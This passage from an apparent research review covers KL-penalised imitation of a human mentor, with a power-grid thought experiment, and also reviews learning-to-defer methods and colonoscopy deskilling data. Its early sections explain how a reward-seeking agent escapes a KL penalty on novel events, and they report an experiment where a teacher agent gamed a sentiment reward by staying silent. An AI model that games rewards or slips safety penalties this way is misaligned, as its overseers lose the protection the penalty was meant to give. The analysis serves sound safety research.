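Suppose a fault spreads through the forty controllers for the first time. Each of the copy's hypotheses about the veteran has a twin that makes the same predictions until such a fault occurs, then predicts that she will do whatever earns the agent the most reward. Her record so far fits both equally well, so it can't lower the twin's weight relative to the original's. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The twins' weights therefore add up to at least 2^(−Δ), and the copy must give the reward-seeking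 behaviour at least that probability.

If Δ is 20, that probability is about one in a million. Anyone who let the copy run the grid would almost certainly never see this behaviour. But an agent looking for reward can choose it, and doing so adds at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, to its divergence from the copy. That limit covers the rest of the agent's life, because once the behaviour has begun, the copy assigns an increasing probability to its continuing. An agent that has imitated the copy until then has not yet used any of the divergence it is allowed.

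More exactly, take any event E that has just happened for the first time, and any target value v below the best the agent thinks it can achieve. Theorem 1 shows that some policy beats the target with a total divergence, in bits, of at most

K(E) + K(U) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the rule for scoring the agent, ξ is the probability the ideal predictor gave to the whole history so far, and d is a small constant. Cohen and colleagues note that adjusting v can make the third term small, though this may reduce the reward. The bound is therefore low when the event is simple, and it has no term for the mentor's character.

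The pessimistic agent's safety proof used the same kind of twin, a world-model in which all reward ends after E. That agent stopped when it was uncertain about the world, whereas this one gets more freedom when it is uncertain about the mentor. The problem comes from combining the copy with an agent that searches it for high-reward possibilities. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a system trained only to imitate people would pose a risk of human extinction.

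### More training data barely helps

The penalty doesn't necessarily work better as the copy sees more of the veteran, because the amount of data doesn't appear in the bound either. More data can help only if the simple events have already happened, so that the next new event takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

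The proof treats reaching a particular time step as an event. Step 2²⁰, a little over a million, is easy to describe because you only need to specify the number 20. The agent takes about a million times as many steps to reach step 2⁴⁰, but specifying 40 takes only one or two more bits than specifying 20.

A sensible model would not predict that the veteran will change her habits at step 2⁴⁰, so these events matter more to the proof than to a control room. But Cohen and colleagues also mention self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent that rebuilds the grid causes unprecedented events itself with each new kind of equipment it adds. This agent-caused shift makes the problem worse, and recordings from before the controllers existed are little help in predicting how the veteran would handle them.

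### Other ways to measure closeness

Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. With a total variation limit of 0.02, the agent could make a disastrous switch 2% of the time even if the veteran never would. A finite KL limit against the veteran herself would rule this out. They also prove that under a total variation limit, even with a perfect copy, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward. The designers were trying to prevent exactly this. Plaut and colleagues' imitator has a similar additive limit, but it never sees a reward, so nothing steers its 2% deviation towards any particular action.

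A chi-squared penalty is much harsher on unlikely actions than a KL penalty. It adds up p²/q over all actions and subtracts 1, where p is the agent's probability of taking an action and q is the copy's. Always taking a one-in-a-million action therefore gives a penalty of almost a million, compared with 13.8 nats under KL. With a chi-squared limit of 100, the agent could take that action only about 1% of the time. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing that chi-squared penalties give guarantees that KL penalties can't. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a version by Laidlaw and colleagues that also takes account of the states the agent visits, which could discourage an agent from building a strange grid. But once a new fault has occurred, the copy may give the right response as low a probability as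 a disastrous one, and a harsher penalty discourages both.

### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations of 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the copy of the mentor. The agent's reward was another program's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply sounded. A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune, so they gave the agent a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, which it could not exceed.

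With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated that silence as neutral, worth 0.5. Short turns also left room for more turns. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the copy gave silence a high probability, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used the same strategy with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations, it chose the original model over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

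Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budgets, which halved the average allowance per token. Silence remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, since a small allowance per token can still be enough to change behaviour permanently.

A penalty of 10 nats corresponds to odds of roughly one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent has probably moved further from people than from the copy. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Mixtral's training text may contain enough badly formatted transcripts to make blank lines a reasonable prediction. The conversations also contained no unprecedented event. In the theorem, the agent's behaviour is simple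 to describe because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple to describe whether or not it does. The experiment does show that an agent can find a simple habit the copy hardly expects and make it the norm for a modest initial penalty.

Later studies of ordinary training found similar weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against one kind of AI judge exploited the judge's errors about as much with a KL penalty, at each of four strengths, as without one. *ARMOR* (2026) offers an explanation: the usual penalty discourages a model from doing things the copy would be unlikely to do, but not from abandoning most of what the copy would do, so the model can settle on a few shortcuts. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), however, the penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model.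 Once the researchers made the reward model itself pessimistic, the penalty became unnecessary and even excluded some good policies.

### An outdated copy and an outdated mentor

A learned copy of a mentor can fall behind a changing world even if the mentor keeps up. Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) argues that a language model can imitate a person as they are today, but not how they would change over years of learning a new field. Ideal Solomonoff induction could in principle imitate that change too, but Byrnes thinks a trained model with fixed weights can't, because it would have to reproduce millions of steps of someone else's learning without learning anything itself. One commenter replied that the model could write notes to itself as it went. Byrnes answered that notes on a truly new subject don't help a reader who can't yet understand them.

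Suppose opening a breaker was the right response to a certain fault in year one, but the veteran has since studied the forty controllers and knows it would now cause a blackout. A copy of her from year one is almost sure she would open the breaker, and assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to her leaving it closed. The agent then receives a penalty of 9.2 nats for leaving it closed and almost none for causing the blackout. The ideal copy in the theorem restrains the agent too little because it is so open-minded, whereas this copy is confidently wrong, so the penalty pushes the agent towards the blackout.

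New recordings of the veteran would correct this copy if she knows what to do. But if she would also open the breaker, they would only make the copy better at predicting her mistake. Engineers could find out which problem they have by testing her on simulated year-eight faults and comparing her choices with the copy's predictions.

If the grid has hardly changed but the veteran has grown rusty from lack of practice, the year-one copy may be a better mentor than she is, and retraining it on her recent decisions would make it worse.

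### Asking the real mentor

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the ordinary copy with the cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which can ask the mentor for help. This copy keeps a shortlist of the most probable hypotheses about the mentor. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and asks her with the remaining probability. Suppose three hypotheses give probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 that the veteran would switch, and she would otherwise hold. The lowest probabilities are 0.1 for switching and 0.4 for holding, so the copy asks half the time. If, for a new fault, one hypothesis gives switching a probability of 1 and another gives holding a probability of 1, the copy always asks.

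As long as the true hypothesis is on the shortlist, the cautious copy never gives an action more probability than the veteran would. An agent within 10 nats of this copy is therefore also within 10 nats of her, and can never do anything she would certainly not do. The designers choose a number α that controls how inclusive the shortlist is, and the chance that the true hypothesis ever drops off is at most α divided by its initial weight. If that weight is 0.001, an α of 0.00005 gives at least a 95% chance that the true hypothesis always stays on the shortlist.

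The copy asks its mentor for help less and less often over time, but the proven limit on its questions is very loose. With two actions and the numbers above, the copy could ask half the time for about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps and stay within the limit. At one step a minute, that is hundreds of times the age of the universe. In a small simulation, the copy asked far less often, about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, as it learned to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's three fussy clients. No client left in any of the 20 runs. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such a copy on the scale of a modern language model. An ensemble of models might approximate one, but they are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible.

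Staying close to a person also limits what the agent can achieve. In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter said that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. People can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if some of the steps towards it look strange to them. Another commenter replied that where past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The first commenter's objection seems stronger for the grid, where the veteran can easily see that supply has improved without knowing how to design the controllers. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and hope for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

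The remedy works well when only the copy is out of date. When the first fault spreads through the controllers, the copy's hypotheses make different predictions, so the agent asks, and a veteran who has kept up gives the right answer. If she hasn't kept up, the agent is asking her just when she is least likely to know the answer. Her wrong answer also becomes evidence about what she would do, so the copy learns to expect it. The agent is still within 10 nats of its mentor, but that no longer guarantees anything useful.

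Another part of the guarantee can be false if the veteran loses skill from lack of practice. The cautious copy's history, unlike the pessimistic agent's, records who chose each action, so a hypothesis can include the veteran losing skill as the agent takes over. The limit on questions allows for this. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the mentor in charge from the start remains unlikely with the copy in charge. But that proof, like Plaut and colleagues' result about reward, assumes that the mentor would behave the same way whoever had chosen the earlier actions.

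## Learning to defer to an expert whose accuracy changes

The pessimistic agent asks its mentor for help when it can't rule out disaster, and the cautious copy asks when its hypotheses about her disagree. Both may ask even if she is no better at the task than they are. In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning that mostly deals with labelling images and documents, the system decides whether to ask solely by comparing how well it and the mentor are likely to do. It should therefore ask fewer questions of a mentor who falls behind, provided it can tell how good she now is. Papers in this field call the mentor an "expert", and until recently most of them assumed that the expert's accuracy never changes.

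### Comparing the mentor with the machine

A system that learns to defer has a classifier, which gives each possible answer a probability, and a rejector, which decides whether to use the classifier's best answer or pass the case to the mentor. Researchers usually train the two together, on cases for which they have both the correct answer and the mentor's. This lets the classifier specialise. In a toy example from Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the mentor does as well as anyone could on one of two groups of cases, so the ideal system trains its classifier only on the other group.

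If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is simple:

defer if P(mentor is right about this case) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right)

Mozannar and Sontag's training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Suppose a classifier gives a case's two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the mentor is right in 90% of such cases. With ideal training, each score is 0.8, 0.2 or 0.9 divided by their total, 1.9, so the two answers score 0.42 and 0.11 and "defer" scores 0.47. Because "defer" has the highest score, the system passes the case to the mentor. Over 1,000 such cases, the mentor would get 900 right and the classifier 800.

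Now suppose her accuracy on these cases has dropped to 70%. The scores should be 0.47, 0.12 and 0.41, and the classifier should answer. But a system with a fixed rule still uses the old scores, so it passes all 1,000 cases to her. She gets 700 right, while the classifier would have gotten 800. The rule was optimal only for a mentor whose accuracy stayed fixed, so its guarantee no longer holds.

A system that accounted for her decline would return these cases to the classifier, which would get 800 right. As long as the classifier's estimate of its own accuracy is correct, a declining mentor can't make such a system less accurate than the classifier alone, a guarantee that schemes that imitate a mentor lack.

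The floor offers little protection if the classifier is also poor. Suppose a new kind of fault spreads through the forty controllers, and the classifier's best answer has a 35% chance of being right, while the veteran has a 40% chance. The rule passes the fault to her. The guarantee still holds, because the system chose the better of the two, but she will be wrong 60% of the time. The rule has no third option, such as putting the grid into a safe state. It also counts a blackout and a mislabelled photograph as one mistake each. Designers could add a safe option for cases where both chances are low, if the year-eight grid still has a safe state.

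Choosing between two poor answers can also waste the information behind each. Suppose that opening a breaker is right when either a storm is coming or the controllers are in a certain mode, but not both. Each is true half the time. Only the veteran knows whether a storm is coming, and only the machine has data on the mode. Either one alone would be right only half the time, but combining their information would always give the right answer. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a system that combines the human's information with the machine's is more accurate than one that must choose between their answers.

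Some designers send unfamiliar cases to the human. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) adds a detector for these cases, but lets designers adjust how readily it sends them to the human, because the algorithm may still do better than the human on some of them.

### Mentors who tire during the day

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, replaced the mentor's fixed accuracy with her accuracy at time t:

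defer if P(mentor is right about this case at time t) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right)

Only the mentor's accuracy depends on the time t, because the task is assumed to stay the same while she changes. Keeping track of time helps only if she is more accurate than the classifier at some times and less accurate at others. Otherwise, the same decision about whether to defer to her is right all day.

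The simpler of the two versions tested learns a separate deferral rule for each time step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next. Before each decision, the network receives the new case and a record of whether the mentor's last answer was correct. In training, this record is updated after every case, but in the tests it is updated only after the network defers.

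The first task was to name the object in a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten kinds of object. The simulated mentors copied the accuracy of three real crowd workers, each of whom had labelled 200 photographs in one session. Worker 454 was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then got much worse. Worker 1004's accuracy fell to about 15% for a while and then recovered. Worker 54 improved at first, declined in the second half and then partly recovered.

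In the second task, the mentor checked chest X-rays for 14 findings, and the mentor's accuracy rose and fell over a working week in a pattern taken from a study of tired trainee radiologists. In the third, the mentor classified tweets as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. For this task, the researchers invented three accuracy patterns: a steady fall from 100% to 55%, a short warm-up followed by fatigue, and improvement with practice.

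| Task and mentor | Fixed rule | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, worker 454 | 90.38% | 93.70% |
| Photographs, worker 1004 | 91.51% | 93.66% |
| Photographs, worker 54 | 93.93% | 94.84% |
| X-rays, general radiology | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| X-rays, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.70% | 92.05% |
| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.14% | 92.48% |
| Tweets, practice | 93.03% | 93.90% |

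The percentages are the combined accuracy of the machine and its mentor. The X-ray figures are AUROC, the chance that the system gives a random X-ray with the finding a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The network did better than the fixed rule every time by deferring more when the mentor was accurate than when she wasn't.

At any given moment, simulated mentors were equally likely to be right about every photograph, whereas real people find some photographs harder than others. Mou and colleagues therefore replayed the three workers' actual answers. The network beat the fixed rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, much as in the simulation, though 200 answers are too few to distinguish the last gain from chance. The replay is good evidence that uneven difficulty doesn't spoil the method, but it can't show that the method would predict how a worker does in their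 next session, because the researchers had calculated the accuracy curves from these same answers.

The drift was also unusually strong. The three workers came from a group of 18, out of 2,571, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of the session. For the X-rays, the researchers first scaled the drift to the range of real radiologists' accuracy, roughly 70% to 89%, and found it too small to change who should decide. They then amplified it until the mentor's accuracy ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100%. They call this a stress test, which is fair, but the need to amplify the drift suggests that a fixed rule may be good enough for ordinary tiredness.

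### What feedback on the mentor adds

Feedback on recent answers hardly mattered in the main experiments. When Mou and colleagues withheld all of it, the network lost 0.36 points for worker 454 and less than 0.05 for the other two. The network had learned in training when each worker usually declined, so the position in the session was nearly all the information it needed. The simpler version, which never receives feedback, did about as well. For the veteran, feedback ought to matter more than elapsed time, because mentor obsolescence, unlike fatigue, mostly doesn't follow a timetable.

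Feedback was more useful when the mentor behaved unexpectedly. In one test, the researchers lowered her accuracy by 15 points for five steps, a drop that nothing in training had suggested. During those steps, feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers. Even with feedback, the network's lead over the fixed rule shrank from 3.33 to 2.43 points for worker 454, from 2.15 to 0.74 for worker 1004 and from 0.90 to 0.15 for worker 54.

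Late feedback, which reflects the mentor's past accuracy, reduced the benefit more than inaccurate feedback did. With worker 454 following the usual pattern, the benefit fell from 0.36 to 0.15 points when outcomes arrived only every ten steps, and to 0.27 when 30% of the reported outcomes were wrong.

In year one, engineers could not have trained a system on records of a mentor's whole eight-year decline. Mou and colleagues tested a small version of this problem by running the system for ten steps beyond the 50 it had trained on, with the mentor's accuracy either staying at its final level or shifting by up to 10 points. For worker 454, the network stayed at least 5.7 points ahead of the fixed rule. But it fell 1.6 points behind that rule when worker 54 got 10 points worse, and 0.5 points behind when worker 1004 got 10 points better. The simpler version, which kept using its last rule, stayed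 ahead in every case. So a detailed model of how a mentor changes can be worse than no model if she later changes in some other way.

### When nobody knows who was right

Feedback requires somebody to know the correct answer. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) describes the usual training as rewarding the mentors who gave the true label and penalising the others, and then considers systems that have no true labels. For an X-ray, a senior doctor's later report may provide the correct answer. After a new kind of fault on the grid, engineers can see the result of the veteran's choice but not what would have happened if she had chosen differently. They could ask other operators, but those operators also trained on the old grid and may share her mistake.

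New kinds of cases are also rare. Suppose the engineers manage to check ten of the veteran's answers to new faults. If she is right 70% of the time, she still has a 38% chance of getting at least eight right, which would make her look as good as a classifier that is right 80% of the time. With 100 checked answers, her chance of getting at least 80 right is only about 2%. But an agent that rebuilds part of the grid every month may never produce 100 comparable faults.

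An expert's recovery is harder to detect than her decline. Suppose the system detects that the veteran's accuracy has dropped to 70% and rightly stops asking her, since the classifier is 80% accurate. She then spends a month on a simulator and reaches 95%. The system no longer collects outcomes from her, so it keeps relying on the classifier and loses 15 percentage points of accuracy.

Mou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. If the system handed over 2% of these cases at random, its average accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points while her accuracy was 70%, and it would get 20 of her answers to check in every 1,000 cases. In a real emergency, though, each such test means acting on an answer that the system expects to be worse than its own. Asking her without acting on the answer would be safer, as Plaut and colleagues'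 agent does when it asks random questions in familiar states.

A more serious limit is that the task itself never changes in these experiments. On the year-eight grid, the estimates of both the classifier's and the veteran's accuracy would be out of date. Suppose the classifier is 80% confident about a new fault but has only a 40% chance of being right, while the veteran has a 60% chance. The system keeps the case instead of deferring to her, which lowers the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. More feedback about her wouldn't help, because the error is in the classifier's confidence.

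*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a system that uses feedback from human reviewers to learn how accurate a language model is at each level of confidence. The feedback arrives late and covers only the cases the system defers to them. It would also mislead the system if the reviewers' knowledge were out of date.

The expert's accuracy changes in Mou and colleagues' experiments, but the machine doesn't cause the change. Labelling one photograph doesn't affect the next one, so agent-caused shift can't occur.

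### When cases and mentors change together

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the cases and the mentors to change at the same time. New kinds of cases can appear, mentors can come and go, and each mentor's accuracy can change from round to round. The system learns the outcome only of the option it chose, which is called bandit feedback.

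The system sometimes chooses at random among all the available answers and mentors so that it doesn't lose track of the other options. At round t it does so with probability t^(−1/3) or one half, whichever is smaller. The t^(−1/3) rate is also the rate at which the Golden Handcuffs agent lets a mentor take over. A system like this would eventually notice that a mentor had recovered, but it would probably take longer the later she recovered.

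In one experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated mentors. Each mentor knew two categories and guessed at the rest, and the categories they knew changed over time. The system adjusted and kept sending most of its questions to mentors who could answer them.

Dang and colleagues also prove that the system's regret, measured against the best fixed rule for choosing between the classifier and the mentors, grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the same simple linear rule is the best of all such rules in every round, by the measure used in training. The rule may take the date or a mentor's condition into account, but if a mentor declines in a way that no such rule captures, the guarantee no longer holds. Even when the assumption holds, low regret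 doesn't ensure accurate decisions if the classifier and all the mentors are poor.

The proof also requires the whole sequence of cases and mentor accuracies to be fixed before the first round. They can vary in any way except in response to what the agent does. The proof therefore doesn't cover an agent that rebuilds the grid, or a veteran who gets rusty because the agent has stopped asking her.

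*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in linking the world to the mentors, which here are forecasting programs. In its model, hidden conditions affect both the quantity to forecast and every mentor's forecast of it. The paper gives the example of a forecaster that is reliable under ordinary demand but gets worse when demand shifts.

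One mentor's answer is therefore evidence about the others. In the simplest version of the model, if two mentors' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, hearing from one removes 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the system's estimate of the other. So the system could update its estimate of a mentor it hasn't consulted for months. On three real datasets, it had a lower average loss than eight methods that learn only from outcomes.

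This technique seems the most promising for a mentor whose accuracy changes with her surroundings. But the system learns how the mentors are related from an archive of every available mentor's forecasts and the outcomes, and no such archive exists for a grid that nobody has run before. Montreuil and colleagues also specify that consulting a mentor changes what the system observes, but not the outcome or the forecasts.

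Engineers could instead treat the year-eight veteran as someone new to the system. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that works with people who weren't in its training data, using a small sample of each person's answers. Retesting the veteran this way every year would catch both decline and recovery. However, the engineers would need test faults with known answers. The method also assumes that the new person comes from the same population as the people in the training data, none of whom would have run a grid with forty controllers.

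The method of Joshi and colleagues (2023) resembles the grid case in a different respect. According to Mou and colleagues, it treats deferral as a series of connected decisions and plans them using a learned model of the environment. That gives a system a reason to consider where each decision will lead. But the method addresses how the task unfolds over time, not changes in a mentor's accuracy.

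### When deferring changes the mentor

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts how many cases it has sent to its mentor in the current session, because each one affects her accuracy. Her accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks, and then falls towards a floor as the count grows. Cases that the machine handles don't tire her. The system plans the whole session around this, so it can keep her fresh for hard cases.

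The researchers scored each method by its average accuracy as the machine's share of cases rose from none to all. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the new method scored 74.0 and the best older one 71.0. On three other sets of images, the new method led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. When the mentor tired very quickly and both methods had trained on that pattern, the lead grew to about 5 points. All the mentors were simulated, but one test copied the decline of real mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

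The mentor's count resets to zero before each session to represent a night's sleep, so a mentor who gets no cases stays as good as she was at the start. That is reasonable for one day but wrong over eight years, because a veteran who never decides anything loses her skill.

*Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (2025) studies algorithmic mentors that update after each use, so choosing one also trains it. For people, the closest models come from research on work and automation. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), how much a worker learns depends on π(1 − π), where π is the AI's reliability. The worker learns most when π is about a half. Raising π from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the AI's mistakes to a tenth, but it also reduces π(1 − π) from 0.09 to about 0.01, leaving the worker with about a ninth as much to learn from.

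Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show how this can feed on itself. Their model is about a person who delegates to an AI, rather than an AI that defers to a person. Let θ be the person's skill and θ_AI the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of tasks that the person delegates. Then

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_AI)²]

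Δ sets how fast unused skill fades, and κ sets how fast habits change. In the first equation, the person gains skill by doing tasks themselves and loses it by delegating them. In the second, they delegate more whenever the AI is better than they are.

If p, the share of tasks a person delegates, never changed, their skill would settle at a single level. If p responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes: the person ends up with full skill and delegates nothing, or ends up with no skill and delegates everything. With θ_AI = 0.5 and Δ = 2, a person whose skill is also 0.5 has a tipping point at p = 1/3. They end up with full skill if they start by delegating 30% of their tasks, and with no skill if they start at 40%. When the person and the AI both have a skill of 0.9, the tipping point is only about 5%.

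A better AI therefore makes the bad outcome easier to reach. The person's results may also improve at first, then fall below what they would have achieved without AI. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show patterns rather than to predict anyone's skill. Its extreme end points are not literal predictions, but the feedback loop is plausible.

A learning-to-defer system that tracks its mentor's accuracy could create the same loop. When the veteran's accuracy falls below the classifier's, the system sends her fewer cases. She gets less practice, her accuracy falls again, and the system sends her fewer still. Each decision is the best one for that case. A fixed rule that kept sending her cases would lose 10 points on each of them but might keep her in practice. Better tracking could therefore speed up her decline, at least when the decline comes from lack of practice.

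The obvious remedy is to send her some cases to maintain her skill. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who handle only unusual cases and failures will lose their proficiency, and proposes that systems make developing their human colleagues one of their goals. In the earlier example, where the classifier is right 80% of the time and the veteran 70%, sending her a tenth of the cases would lower accuracy by 1 point on average. That loss could be worth accepting to have a mentor who can still take over in year eight. The optimal rule would never send her these cases, because it depends only on who is more likely to be right about the present case. Routine cases would maintain only her routine skills, so she would still need some way to learn about the forty controllers.

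No published learning-to-defer system appears to include both a machine whose actions create new kinds of cases and a mentor who loses skill when the machine stops deferring. Researchers could start with Zhang and colleagues' simulation, add a second measure of the mentor's condition that falls over weeks of disuse instead of hours of work, and let the machine's answers affect which cases come next. They would need realistic figures for how fast skill fades, which can only come from people at work, such as doctors who have grown used to AI assistance.

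## Endoscopists after AI assistance

The most discussed evidence on how AI assistance affects doctors' own skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared how well experienced doctors at four Polish centres detected precancerous growths without AI, before and after its use became routine. Their unaided detection fell by about a fifth, though later studies disagree about whether such a fall is real or lasting.

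The AI in this study never requests help. It draws a box on the screen around anything suspicious, and the doctor does everything else. When the AI is off, the doctor must find the growths alone, so the centres rely on the doctor still being as skilled as before. The comparison is like returning the grid's veteran operator to the year-one grid, because the AI is gone and the task is unchanged.

### Unaided detection before and after

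The growths are called adenomas. Some turn into cancer, so doctors remove any they find. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Many patients have no adenomas, so a rate of 28% doesn't mean that the doctor missed some in the other 72% of colonoscopies, and nobody knows how many the doctor did miss. According to an abstract from the *Sixth Annual Mediclinic Middle East Research Conference*, each extra percentage point in the rate is associated with about a 3% lower risk of colon cancer over the next year.

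The four centres introduced AI in late 2021. After that, it switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with unaided ones from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures with AI available, to allow the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

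| | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, after AI | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma unaided were 31% lower once AI was in use (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). Applied to the original rate of 28.4%, that odds ratio gives a rate of about 21.5%, with an interval of roughly 17% to 26%.

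The rate fell at all four centres, but unevenly among the doctors. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26.4%, so they account for about two thirds of the decline.

### Other explanations for the fall

Nobody randomised doctors to exposure to AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The patients changed a little. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues point out that this should have raised the rate. But the patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it, and age was the strongest predictor in the data. The adjusted estimate accounts for both sex and age, but it only divides age into under 60 and 60 or over. It can't fully account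 for why patients came, because the reason was missing from the records for more than a third of them.

The workload changed much more. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer growths. Poland had suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could have distorted the result. They also had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

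Some evidence from Montreal suggests that tiredness within a day isn't the explanation. In *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* (2026), the unaided detection rate was 39.4% for a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 40.9% for later ones. But this is weak evidence about tiredness over a winter in which a centre's patient numbers nearly double.

The AI-assisted rate is harder to interpret. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. Added to the original unaided rate of 28.4%, that would give over 36%, but assisted doctors in Poland reached only 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that the doctors had got worse and the AI made up only part of the loss. They add that the same effect may have weakened the unaided doctors in earlier trials, making AI look more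 useful than it was. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also have lowered both rates, and the study can't separate these explanations.

Osmani also doubts that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period because they thought experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that time for unrelated reasons. That is a reasonable argument against ordinary drift, but it also makes a rapid loss of skill less plausible. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. In Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, a Czech news report, Romańczyk concedes that the team couldn't tell whether the doctors saw less or carried out the examination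 differently.

Lack of practice seems an especially weak explanation. The doctors still performed 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, not far below the 795 in the first. If the fall is real, it happened while they were still doing almost half their recorded cases alone. This counts against the idea of maintaining a mentor's skill by sending her a tenth of the routine cases, because practice may do little for a mentor who searches less carefully now that she usually has help.

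*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that two related measures didn't decline significantly. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did fall by about a fifth too, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this measure is noisier. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. This is mildly reassuring, but so few were found that the study could easily have missed a decline of a fifth.

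The researchers have themselves become more cautious. In comments published by The Hospitalist, they describe the fall as "a genuine change in behavior". In a later reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, they call for rigorous trials and say they designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the question, which seems the right way to treat it.

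### A deferral rule set before AI arrived

Suppose that the fall was real and that a machine could examine patients alone, finding adenomas in 25.3% of them. The study included no such machine, and the 25.3% is the assisted doctors' detection rate. In autumn 2021, a hospital writes a rule that sends each patient to the doctor or the machine, whichever has the higher detection rate. The doctor's rate is 28.4%, so every patient goes to the doctor.

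| Per 1,000 similar patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Doctor, as the rule assumes | 284 |
| Machine | 253 |
| Doctor, after AI became routine | 224 |

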